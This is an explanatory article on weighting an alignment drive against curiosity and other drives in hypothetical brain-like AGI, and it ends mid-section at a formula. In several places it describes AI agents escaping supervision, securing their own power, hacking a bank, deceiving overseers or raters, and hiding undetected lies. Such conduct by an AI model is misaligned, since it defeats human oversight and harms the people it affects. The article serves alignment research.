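# Weighting an alignment drive against curiosity, competence and other innate drives in brain-like AGI

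## What is an alignment drive, and why would the agent need other drives too?

An alignment drive is a part of an AI agent's reward function that designers add so that the agent comes to care about people or to accept human correction. The idea belongs to the study of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI with general human-level ability that uses learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Researchers who expect such a system suppose that it would learn mostly from its own experience, and that a short hand-written reward function would determine what that experience teaches it to want. Other parts of the reward function would reward things like novelty or a full battery. Without these rewards, the agent might learn very little or break down. How well the alignment drive worked would depend on how much it counts, when it counts, and what the agent does when two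 drives favour different actions.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has done most of the detailed writing on this problem. His work consists of arguments informed by wide reading in neuroscience, and he calls some of his hypotheses armchair work that needs experimental data. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he counts himself, Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver among a small group who think AI research will return to the kind of agent that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s, before large language models became dominant. Adam Marblestone, who explains Byrnes's theory favorably in an essay for *Asterisk*, grants that the theory has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could arrive sooner or later than that.

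### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives a number rating how well it is doing, and adjusts itself to get high numbers more often. The reward function is the fixed rule that produces the number. It is a tiny part of the code but has an enormous effect. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two numbers were swapped, the same training would make the program superb at losing.

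The reward function scores what is happening now. An agent that plans also needs to predict what a plan will bring before committing to it, and the value function is that learned prediction. In the textbook version, the value of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a constant factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The agent improves its predictions by comparing them with what happens.

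Suppose a mouse smells cheese and then eats it, which gives a reward of 1. The value of the smell is the reward the mouse predicts. It starts at 0, and each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the predicted and actual reward. The value is 0.1 after one meal and 0.19 after two, and it gradually approaches 1. If someone then removes the cheese but leaves the smell, the value falls by a tenth of its current level with each experience.

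When the mouse later decides whether to follow a smell, it uses its value function. The reward function affects that decision mainly through its earlier role in training the value function. Likewise, an alignment drive would influence any particular choice mostly through the values it had already helped to shape. So even a correctly coded drive can have little effect on behaviour if the learning went badly.

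Reinforcement learning researchers have written a lot about learning values but very little about choosing the reward function. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook will have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should contain. He calls what the right reward function for an AGI would be "an open question".

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

*Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), a chapter of Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, describes a brain-like version of the two-part design (a fixed rule and a learned guess). Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum. Its outputs are close to noise early in life and become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus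 and the brainstem, doesn't learn in this way. The genome specifies its rules, which Byrnes compares to the special-purpose code in tax software, such as a rule that a return from a certain state needs a certain form. For example, one rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and cutting back on growth.

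Sending reward to the Learning Subsystem is one of these jobs, and it is how Byrnes explains why similar learning machinery ends up doing such different things in different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might send reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a person's for gaining social status. (He admits that he is oversimplifying.)

The Steering Subsystem also has its own sensory processing. In mice, a brainstem circuit triggers running from an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the visual field, since the blob is often a bird. The genome couldn't have used the visual cortex for this, because the cortex learns its own patterns and no gene can specify in advance which neurons, if any, will represent a blob.

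That limit is a more serious obstacle for an alignment drive than for blobs. Human welfare is a learned concept, like debt or soy sauce, and is stored where the hand-written rule cannot look it up. Marblestone identifies this as the symbol grounding problem from cognitive science, which asks how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes's proposed answer is a set of circuits in the Learning Subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors. They learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as trigger crying, fleeing or reward. Once trained, they let an abstract thought set off an innate reaction.

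*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an innate circuit that can detect a big spider in view, but not one that a person merely knows is in the room. If only the value function generalised from one case to the other, the brain would eventually learn that only visible spiders bring negative reward, and the person could come to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. If the reward circuitry itself takes in learned predictions, the thought of the nearby spider keeps producing negative reward, and the avoidance lasts. On this view, a person can get a reward just by thinking, for instance on realising that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. AI researchers rarely build agents that way. An alignment drive would probably need a similar mechanism, since most of the people the agent should care about are out of its sight most of the time.

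Marblestone cites brain evidence that fits Byrnes's picture but could fit other theories too, and he calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as Marblestone would expect if evolution had put its purpose-built machinery there. He also points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that feed separate compartments of the fly's learning centre. Even the claim that the brain does reinforcement learning is disputed, though Byrnes thinks much of the dispute is over definitions. In his view, the brain doesn't run the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that label, but animals do repeat actions that have been rewarded, which is what psychologists first used the term to describe.

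### Drives and desires

An innate drive is one component of the reward function, such as hunger, pain or curiosity. A desire is a concept that the agent has learned to see as good in itself because the concept was active just before a reward arrived.

An innate drive differs from a learned desire, such as a mouse's desire for cheese. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse because the mouse has a hunger drive, not because cheese is itself a reward. Since the idea of cheese was active just before the signals came, the mouse ends up wanting cheese. A mouse that has never encountered cheese has the same drive but doesn't have this desire. People also learn desires this way, on a larger scale. Many want to get out of debt and want world peace, though their genes contain nothing about either.

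Byrnes adds that a desire lasts only while it tracks a real pattern in the reward function, because a brain keeps learning all its life and desires that stop predicting reward fade. This is why the reward function needs an alignment drive, even if simply bringing the agent up well might seem easier. Byrnes mentions people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees kindly from birth in a human household and have come to regret it. On his account, upbringing does matter, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, but something innate has to respond to it. An agent that keeps learning will also eventually leave the environment it was raised in.

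### Which drives could the agent not do without?

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories: those general intelligence may require, others that humans have, and anything else a programmer might invent.

Curiosity is Byrnes's main candidate for a drive that AGI needs. In machine learning, a curiosity drive rewards the agent for novelty, surprise or progress in learning. Researchers found they needed something like it for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that an agent without it hardly ever scores. Byrnes assumes that AGI algorithms will also need a curiosity drive, and that without one they "just won't work".

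He regards this as a problem of getting started, though, and thinks designers could probably switch the curiosity drive off later. An AGI that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information and chase surprises anyway, because it has learned that doing so helps with inventing things. A newborn agent has no such experience, so the reward function has to push it towards the unfamiliar. The argument is plausible but, as Byrnes presents it, untested at the scale that matters. If he is right, the agent needs its strongest push towards novelty while its first desires are forming.

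Curiosity alone might also lead the agent to the wrong subjects. Byrnes imagines an agent that spends eternity in its own head running Rule 110, a simple computational rule that generates intricate patterns, and never takes an interest in the physical world. Another might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people. He therefore suggests a further drive to attend to human activity and language. Newborn babies seem to have such a drive, as there is evidence that the brainstem forces attention onto faces and speech sounds. He thinks it would be easy to build, since a program that can tell speech from other noise would do, and it too might be necessary only early in training. This drive would make the agent notice people, but it would not make the agent care about their welfare.

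Other innate human drives include hunger, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders and, most important here, the social instincts that underlie love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require these social instincts, because some people lack them. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and they understood science and language, carried out elaborate plans, and could have passed a quiz on ethics, though ethics didn't motivate them. He adds that autistic people and people with schizophrenia are also generally intelligent, and that their social drives differ in other ways.

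The examples show that intelligence survives large changes in the social drives. They give weaker support to his conclusion that no part of the social instincts is essential, since he concedes that sociopaths keep some of them and find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys. The first claim is still enough to cause trouble, because if a developer can get a capable agent without building in any kindness, kindness won't arise by accident.

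Developers can also give an AI drives that no animal has ever had. For example, a programmer who wants an AI to make money will put the bank balance in the reward function. Byrnes expects this would work until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. He predicts that, by default, developers will combine the drives that intelligence requires with invented ones like this, and will look into human social drives only after their AGIs are running.

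### Two kinds of alignment drive

One kind of alignment drive is prosocial and makes the agent care about people. The obvious model is the human case. Byrnes proposes that a single "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four streams of reward, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us. Schadenfreude and the urge to pick fights belong to the enemy streams. Alignment researchers are interested in the two friend streams.

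Sympathy Reward is positive when a person one regards as a friend seems happy and negative when that person seems to suffer, even if one only imagines it. Its most obvious effect is that people want to make their friends feel better. Byrnes thinks it also explains much of the appeal of general principles, such as the duty to prevent suffering, because it has made the thought of them feel good. The reward depends on how the other person seems to be doing, which can differ from how they really are, and it can weaken or even reverse depending on how one sees them.

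Approval Reward is positive when such a person seems to think well of you and negative when they seem to think badly of you. It makes people want credit for helping and dread blame for harming. Byrnes thinks it also leads people to pursue status and to want to follow the norms of those they admire. It can encourage flattery, lying and hiding mistakes, but it can also restrain sympathy. Someone moved only by other people's feelings would have some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is what usually stops people from wanting to.

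Both names refer to clusters of situations in which the proposed circuit emits reward, not to components that anyone has located in a brain. Byrnes says the circuit itself is a hypothesis.

The other kind of alignment drive supports corrigibility, the disposition to let humans correct, redirect or shut down the agent. With this approach, a designer wouldn't need the agent to share human values in every detail, because people could keep fixing its mistakes. Among the drives a programmer might invent, Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but he warns that "no one knows how to implement this one!" Code can read a battery level or a bank balance but not what a person wants, and using a substitute measure changes what the agent learns. To use Byrnes's example, a penalty for lying is the same rule as a penalty for getting caught lying, though the first sounds like a good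 idea and the second a bad one, because the reward function can penalize only the lies it detects.

Prosocial drives are in a slightly better position because human brains prove that they can exist, while there is no such proof in nature for an agent that stays under outside control. But neuroscientists don't know how the brain implements prosocial drives, so developers can't yet write those either. The two kinds of alignment drive may also overlap. Byrnes suspects that Approval Reward underlies much of ordinary people's readiness to help and defer.

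### Other lists of drives

In online discussions with Byrnes, Jacob Cannell has argued for a different inventory of drives, with curiosity and empowerment at its core. Empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future situation. Cannell thinks that an agent in a complex world with few obvious rewards needs some such general motive to learn anything, and that much of what Byrnes treats as innate grows out of it. He thinks people seek status, for instance, because status is a form of influence. Byrnes replies that it is more natural to derive the desire for influence from other drives. A drive for status, or nearly any other drive, will give an agent reasons to want influence, so the reward function doesn't need a separate term for empowerment.

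They disagree about how many separate circuits evolution had to build, but their views on safety are close. Cannell calls curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe by themselves and wants them only to get the agent started. He believes that designers must add something for altruism, and he suspects that this part will be more fragile than the general learning motive and harder to scale up. So the shorter list of drives doesn't make the alignment drive easier to fit in. If anything, it makes this harder, because the alignment drive would have to share the reward function with an explicit drive for control.

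Marblestone leans towards a long list of innate drives. In 2016 he proposed that the brain trains different parts of the cortex with many highly specific signals. He argues that rewards for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach an animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for play, exploration, mimicry, bonding and other things nobody has named. Songbirds are his best-studied example. Dopamine neurons in a young bird fire according to whether a note has moved closer to the tutor's song or further from it, and the same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Even this one well-understood drive involves a stored memory, a comparison and a switch that depends on who is present.

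The most concrete engineering proposal comes from LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what will happen next, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The sixth, a cost module, measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number, which the agent tries to keep low. It consists of a hardwired intrinsic cost, which training cannot change, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun (2022) draws the same division in his colloquium slides. The intrinsic cost is a reward function and the critic is a value function, except that the agent minimises discomfort instead of maximising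 reward.

LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives examples of what the intrinsic cost might contain, which Byrnes collects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). The examples include pain, hunger, curiosity and, for a legged robot, the satisfaction of standing up. Social drives would make the agent feel good when it is in human company, is praised or sees people happy, and bad when it sees them in pain. The configurator could modulate the intrinsic cost module so that different drives are stronger at different times.

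Byrnes's objection begins with the point that ordinary drives, though not hostile, make it useful for an agent to control its circumstances. An agent that dislikes hunger and realises people might decline to recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. One that dislikes pain has a reason to make sure nobody can inflict it, and a curious one that people might keep bored has a reason to escape their supervision.

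He considers two replies. The first is that designers could delete the troublesome drives, but curiosity is plausibly essential, and useful goals such as designing a solar cell raise the same difficulty. The second is that people could simply treat their AIs well. That works with most human beings because they have kindness and loyalty of their own, but sociopaths, who also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, don't reliably treat people well in return.

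The agent's concern for people therefore has to come from the social terms. LeCun describes these in a few sentence fragments, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could turn the fragments into code that produces real concern for people. Even if someone did, the agent would have some drives that favour human control and others that work against it, and Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the prosocial ones to "win out". He points out that most people have the same mixture of drives, and that they sometimes act kindly and sometimes benefit themselves at someone else's expense.

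## What does a drive's weight actually control?

If an agent has some drives that favour people and others that work against them, the obvious remedy is to give the favourable ones bigger numbers. The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum. At every step each drive emits a signal, the code multiplies that signal by the drive's weight, and the agent receives the total:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

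Here r₁ might measure novelty, r₂ the battery level, and r₃ how well a person seems to be doing. Only the ratios between the weights matter to a planner, since doubling all of them doubles every total and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. So the weights look like exchange rates. If novelty has a weight of 1 and a person's welfare has a weight of 4, the agent should accept a one-unit loss of welfare only in return for more than four units of novelty.

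The programmer decides what counts as a unit, though, so a weight means little until one knows how large the signal can get. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives an example from current practice, using search agents, which are AI systems that look up documents to answer a question. Their reward is a score for the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the relevant documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the search bonus can never exceed 0.25, and a fully correct answer always outranks a worthless one. The bonus can still reverse the order of two answers whose scores are closer. An answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search totals 0.75, which beats an answer that scores 0.6 after a useless search. To help choose the weight, the researchers applied several candidates to thousands of saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts.

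They also found that the search bonus matters when every attempt at a question earns the same answer score. The bonus alone then determines which attempts the training reinforces, however small its weight. A brain-like agent would presumably spend many hours alone with its alignment drive inactive. During those hours, a lightly weighted curiosity drive would determine most of what it learns.

The search agents' bonus is safe because its total over the whole task is capped, but an innate drive may have no such cap in an agent that runs for years.

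### A small reward that never stops

Suppose an agent wants to take apart a machine that someone depends on, and studying the parts would earn it a curiosity reward of 0.05 per step indefinitely. Starting the project would trigger a one-time penalty of w from the alignment drive. If the agent leaves the machine alone, it gets nothing from either drive. A designer who compares w with the per-step curiosity reward might set w to 1, twenty times as large, and think the machine is safe.

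But the agent compares discounted totals. If γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward, the total for a constant reward c has a simple form:

c + cγ + cγ² + … = c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the curiosity stream is worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The penalty deters the agent only if w exceeds 5, so the designer's choice of 1 is far too small. With γ = 0.999, the stream is worth 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, and w must exceed 50. The weights are the same in both cases, but the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead in the first and 1,000 in the second.

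Now suppose the alignment drive emits the penalty on every step while the person suffers. Both streams have the same factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which cancels out, so the agent goes ahead only if w is less than 0.05. Any w above 0.05 stops it at either discount factor, and the designer's choice of 1 is far more than enough.

One of the two assumptions behind this result is that the agent keeps thinking about the machine's owner. Sympathy Reward stops when one isn't thinking of the suffering friend, and Byrnes observes in *Social drives 1* that the easiest way to end the displeasure is to look away and think about something else. An agent that thought of the owner on one step in ten would need a w of about 0.5. If it thought of the owner only at the start, the penalty would again be a single event, and the threshold for w would go back to 5 or 50.

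The other assumption is that the curiosity reward does not fade. If it shrinks by 1 percent per step, the whole stream is worth only about 2.5 at the shorter horizon and 4.5 at the longer one, so a single penalty of 5 would deter the agent in both cases. Whether the reward fades depends on how the designer defines curiosity and whether the agent can always find something new.

A delay further weakens the alignment drive's influence. If the penalty comes only when the owner discovers the damage 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks it to about 37 percent of its size.

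| How the two drives pay out | w must exceed, if γ = 0.99 | w must exceed, if γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty, at once | 5 | 50 |
| One penalty, 100 steps later | 13.7 | 55.3 |
| One penalty, at once; curiosity fades by 1% per step | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Penalty on every tenth step | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on every step | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Curiosity starts at 0.05 in every row, yet the threshold varies by a factor of more than a thousand. So saying that an alignment drive has a "high weight" isn't very informative without also saying when it fires, for how long, and how far ahead the agent plans.

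Part of the trouble is that designers include curiosity only to get the agent to learn. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix a person's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. In the example, the sum still includes novelty at its full weight long after novelty has stopped teaching the agent anything useful, and this mistake does more harm the longer the agent's horizon.

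### The balanced option that no weights select

Even with correct totals, an agent that chooses plans by weighted sum can't pick certain compromises. Suppose it scores three plans on curiosity and on people's welfare. An all-out research plan scores (10, 0), constant caretaking scores (0, 10), and a modest research plan that leaves people fairly well off scores (4, 4). No positive weights give the modest plan the highest total.

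Let p be the weight on curiosity and 1 − p the weight on welfare. The two extreme plans then total 10p and 10(1 − p), and the modest plan totals 4. For any p, at least one extreme plan totals 5 or more, so the modest plan never wins. Rating each plan by the lower of its two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 4, which selects the modest plan.

The weighted sum discards the modest plan even though all three plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available plan beats any of them on one score without doing worse on another. On a graph with curiosity on one axis and welfare on the other, the straight line between the two extreme plans passes through (5, 5), and the modest plan lies inside that line, nearer the origin. It therefore sits in a dent in the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal plans. Choosing weights is like choosing the slope of a ruler and sliding it outwards, and the weighted sum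 picks the last point the ruler touches. Whatever the slope, that point is never the modest plan.

This is well known in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is a list of numbers instead of one. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, note that some of the best trade-offs can lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting makes them optimal.

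If the modest plan scored (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line and win for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. At (4, 4) it never wins, so the agent's behaviour jumps. At p = 0.49 the agent devotes itself entirely to people, while at p = 0.51 it ignores them, and it behaves the same way for every p from there up to 1. A designer who raised the weight on welfare from 0.1 to 0.4 and saw no improvement might reasonably conclude that the weight had no effect, even though raising it just past 0.5 would have made the agent devote itself entirely to people.

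A good objection to this example is that the agent could toss a coin between the two extreme plans, for an average of (5, 5), which beats the modest plan on both scores. It could also alternate, with research one day and caretaking the next. Such mixing works for choices that come up often and leave no lasting damage, and there the weighted sum loses nothing of value. The objection is weaker for one-time choices. A single coin toss leaves people with 10 or 0, not 5, and if a score of 0 means that people have died, the agent can't alternate. Alignment researchers worry about these choices most. Nobody knows how often a real AGI would face options like those in the example.

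A weighted sum also can't give one drive strict priority over another when scores can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose designers want welfare to come first, with curiosity only breaking ties, so they give welfare a weight of 1,000 and curiosity a weight of 1. A plan that gains 10 units of curiosity and loses 0.009 units of welfare still raises the total, because the curiosity gain adds 10 and the welfare loss subtracts only 9. A larger weight on welfare shrinks the loss the agent will accept but never eliminates it. A large enough weight does give strict priority when scores come in whole steps and the lower-priority drive's score has a ceiling, as with the search agents' fully right and fully wrong answers.

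### From reward weights to learned desires

The calculations so far assumed that the agent predicts its future rewards exactly. A brain-like agent would have to learn its predictions, and setting a drive's weight to 10 in the code does not give the agent a desire of strength 10.

*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would respond very strongly to the drug, but only after they had taken it. The decision beforehand depends on their value function, which rates the plan as bad. So a large reward has no effect on behaviour if the person never experiences it. Likewise, an alignment drive has no effect on behaviour until the agent has had experiences that trigger it.

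A badly set weight might not be so serious for today's language models, because training on human text gives them a lot of human-like behaviour before they receive any reward. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that brain-like AGI would lack this head start. If such an agent watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns where the queue leads, but it doesn't thereby start to want ice cream or want him to have any. On Byrnes's account, the agent would have no other source of kindness to make up for a badly set weight.

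Three things affect how a drive's weight shapes an agent's desires. One is credit assignment, the process that determines which of the thoughts and actions before a reward become stronger. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. You take a bite, and the taste triggers reward. Just before that, you may have thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close, that it was time to take out your wallet, and that you should raise the slice to your mouth. Many of these thoughts get some of the credit and become more likely in similar situations.

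The reward's size affects the total amount of strengthening, but not which thoughts receive it. Suppose an alignment drive fires when a sad person smiles at the agent. The agent's preceding thought might have been "she feels better", "she is smiling", or "I told her what she wanted to hear". These would grow into three very different desires, even though the drive's weight would be the same in each case.

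A drive's influence also depends on how often its signal occurs. Under the learning rule from the mouse and cheese example, each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the learned value and the reward. Suppose the alignment drive emits a reward of 1 for helping someone, and curiosity emits 0.2 for looking into something new. An agent that has helped twice and explored a hundred times values helping at 0.19 and exploring at 0.20, so for the moment the alignment drive has slightly less influence than curiosity, despite having five times the weight.

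With more practice at helping, that gap would close in the alignment drive's favour. Unreliable detection causes a more lasting problem. If the reward function gives a penalty of 1 for harming people but detects the harm only one time in ten, the learned value of harming people settles near −0.1 instead of −1. The result is worse if the agent can tell which harms will be detected, because it learns that those are bad and the rest are neutral. Raising the weight then makes the agent more averse to detectable harm but leaves it neutral about the rest.

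The order in which desires form also matters, because an agent's existing desires influence which experiences it chooses next. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes so as not to get addicted, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It is welcome when the agent is protecting desires its designers like, but not when they would have wanted to correct those desires. Curiosity is probably strongest at the start, so an agent may well acquire firm interests before it has interacted much with people. If it then avoids situations that would change those interests, a well-chosen weight on the alignment drive may never take effect. Byrnes adds that the outcome would then depend on which desires formed early, and so possibly on details of the training environment or even the random seed. He considers this path-dependence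 a minor peril, because one can still make some guesses about the result.

### Do desires follow the reward function?

How much the weights matter in the long run depends on whether an agent's desires gradually come to match its reward function. Turner's essay argues against assuming that they do. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was thinking about, which was mostly rubbish and bins. When the AI later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself. Its training has strengthened thoughts about putting rubbish away, and pressing the button would only turn it into an agent that cares about buttons.

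Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, in answer to the common objection that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward should produce agents that aim at reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He thinks a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement of how good things are.

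On this view, a drive's weight sets how strongly it reinforces certain thoughts during training, not an exchange rate between values in the finished agent. An agent trained with a weight of 4 on welfare and 1 on novelty need not trade the two at four to one, or trade them at all. It could learn a firm habit of not harming people and apply it without any comparison. It could also end up with no concern for people, if training strengthened the wrong thoughts.

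In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning with a learned model of the world. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to plan with such a model, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to it, although Turner thinks its key lessons hold more generally. Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that some AI systems will aim at reward, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

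Byrnes agrees that an agent needn't want reward itself, but he thinks continued learning keeps pulling the agent's values towards the reward function, including the errors and loopholes the designers overlooked.

The mechanism is ordinary correction by experience. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), also by Byrnes, gives the example of a child who loves tofu and sees feta for the first time. The child may well like the look of it because the two foods resemble each other, but if the feta tastes bad, the liking ends at the first bite. Byrnes uses the example to argue against the researcher Beren Millidge, who proposed that empathy arises by itself because the brain represents my being happy and your being happy in similar ways. Byrnes accepts that this overlap might give a baby a moment of good feeling when somebody else gets a hug. But the baby feels no hug and gets no reward, so the value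 function soon learns the difference. On this account, an agent with a weight of zero on people's welfare can't keep a concern for them that it picked up by accident.

Millidge's position is harder to dismiss in some environments. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that for a young social animal, other individuals' well-being often predicts its own, because contented companions are more likely to feed it. Byrnes replies that this lesson lasts only while the animal depends on others. He gave up many childhood habits once his situation changed, and he sees no reason this one would be different.

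The distinction in *Two notions of a goal* between learning what to want and acting on what one wants explains much of the disagreement. An agent with a training cut-off no longer learns after deployment and only acts. Its desires stay as training left them, whether or not they match the reward function, and Turner's picture fits this case well. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once, so the reward function keeps correcting its desires. Brain-like AGI would be this second kind of agent.

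Even for such an agent, correction needs experience. The ratio of the weights should eventually show up in its desires about situations it meets repeatedly. In situations it avoids or meets only once, its behaviour will depend on how earlier lessons generalise. The agent would carry out a plan to escape human control only once, and Byrnes points out that an update afterwards comes too late.

### Is a single number enough?

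All of this assumes that the drives are combined into one number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton defended that assumption in *Reward is enough* (2021), hypothesising that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might need to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. They argue that a single reward can also cover several goals, because one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases.

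Vamplew and colleagues reply that this is backwards. A single number is a list of length one, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but not the reverse. They also point to the limits of linear weights described above, and they find the pebble collector alarming because it closely resembles the imagined superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

Their evidence from biology shows less than they claim. They point to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that may hold something like a common currency for different goods. The value recorded there for food is higher when an animal is hungry, and the value for a drink is higher when the animal is thirsty, so the exchange rates change with the animal's state. They also argue that pain and hunger work on such different time scales that no single reward signal could combine them. These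 findings count against fixed weights but not against a single reward number, since a reward function can scale each drive according to the body's state before adding them. Byrnes's version of the brain's reward function, in which eating is good when one is hungry, already works this way.

The mathematical objection also applies more to the linear sum than to the single number. A reward function could track a running total for each drive and reward the agent only for increases in the lower total. Suppose the agent scores (10, 0) on one step and (0, 10) on the next. The lower total is 0 after the first step and 10 after the second, so the agent receives a single number each time, 0 and then 10. Without discounting, these rewards add up to 10, the lower of the two final totals, as the lower-score rule requires. The reward function needs a memory, because rewarding the lower score at each step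 would give 0 both times. The exception is strict priority over finely varying scores, which Vamplew and colleagues correctly say no single number can represent.

Vamplew and colleagues' practical case for separate scores is better. An agent that learns only the sum cannot tell which drive a past reward came from, so if its designers change the weights, it has to relearn much of what it knows. An agent that keeps a separate prediction for each drive can adapt almost at once. It can also report which drives it sacrificed for others and how other weights would have changed its choice, whereas an agent with a single score can report little more than that its choice scored highest. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With separate objectives,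 it could notice that it doesn't know which trade-off people would want, and then ask someone or shut down safely.

Separate scores for each drive would let people see that curiosity was outweighing the alignment drive before this did much harm. But Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. The scores are also only as accurate as the signals they are based on, so an honesty score would miss lies that nobody detects.

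Silver has since backed a more flexible design in a proposal called the Era of Experience, which Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Users would rate how satisfied they were, and the reward function would use the ratings to improve how it "selects or combines signals" from the environment. Designers would no longer have to guess fixed weights in advance, and a small amount of human feedback could correct a large amount of independent learning. Byrnes thinks the plan won't work, because if people's satisfaction sets the weights, an agent can raise its reward by deceiving people or forcing them to give good ratings, as well as by improving their lives.

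## Can curiosity and competence crowd it out during learning?

Even if designers choose the weights well, a drive that frequently rewards the agent has an advantage during learning over one that rarely does. Curiosity provides frequent rewards because almost everything is new to a young agent. A competence drive does too, whether it rewards the agent for getting better at things or, like Cannell's empowerment, for gaining influence. An alignment drive would produce a reward signal only when the agent was thinking about a person and something good or bad seemed to be happening to them.

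Suppose again that helping someone earns a reward of 1 and looking into something new earns 0.2. A beginner's attempts to help succeed one time in twenty, so they earn 0.05 on average. An agent that mostly repeats whatever has earned more so far will therefore spend most of its time exploring. It gets good at opening boxes and taking machines apart but learns little about what people need. With practice, its attempts to help might succeed nine times in ten and earn 0.9 on average, more than four times as much as exploring. The agent doesn't find this out, because it would first have to make many attempts that earn only 0.05 on average.

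An adult who takes up the violin puts up with the early months because she can foresee the result, but a newborn agent doesn't know enough to foresee it. A competence drive could help if it rewards improvement, since the agent has a lot of room to improve at helping. A competence drive that rewards mastery or control favours whatever the agent already does well.

Desires form from the same lopsided experience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suspects that the order of learning is a problem even among social desires. He thinks an agent would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the impression it makes affects what the other person does next, and a predictive learner easily picks up on that effect.

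The same essay contains two ideas that could make the alignment drive produce reward more often. The agent could watch a lot of online video, which could trigger Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since the people on screen aren't thinking about the agent. Designers could also make attending to people rewarding in itself. Byrnes doesn't estimate how much either would help.

Nobody has measured any of this with an alignment drive. The nearest evidence comes from exploration bonuses, which are curiosity rewards that researchers add to a task reward such as a game score:

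r = r_E + λr_I

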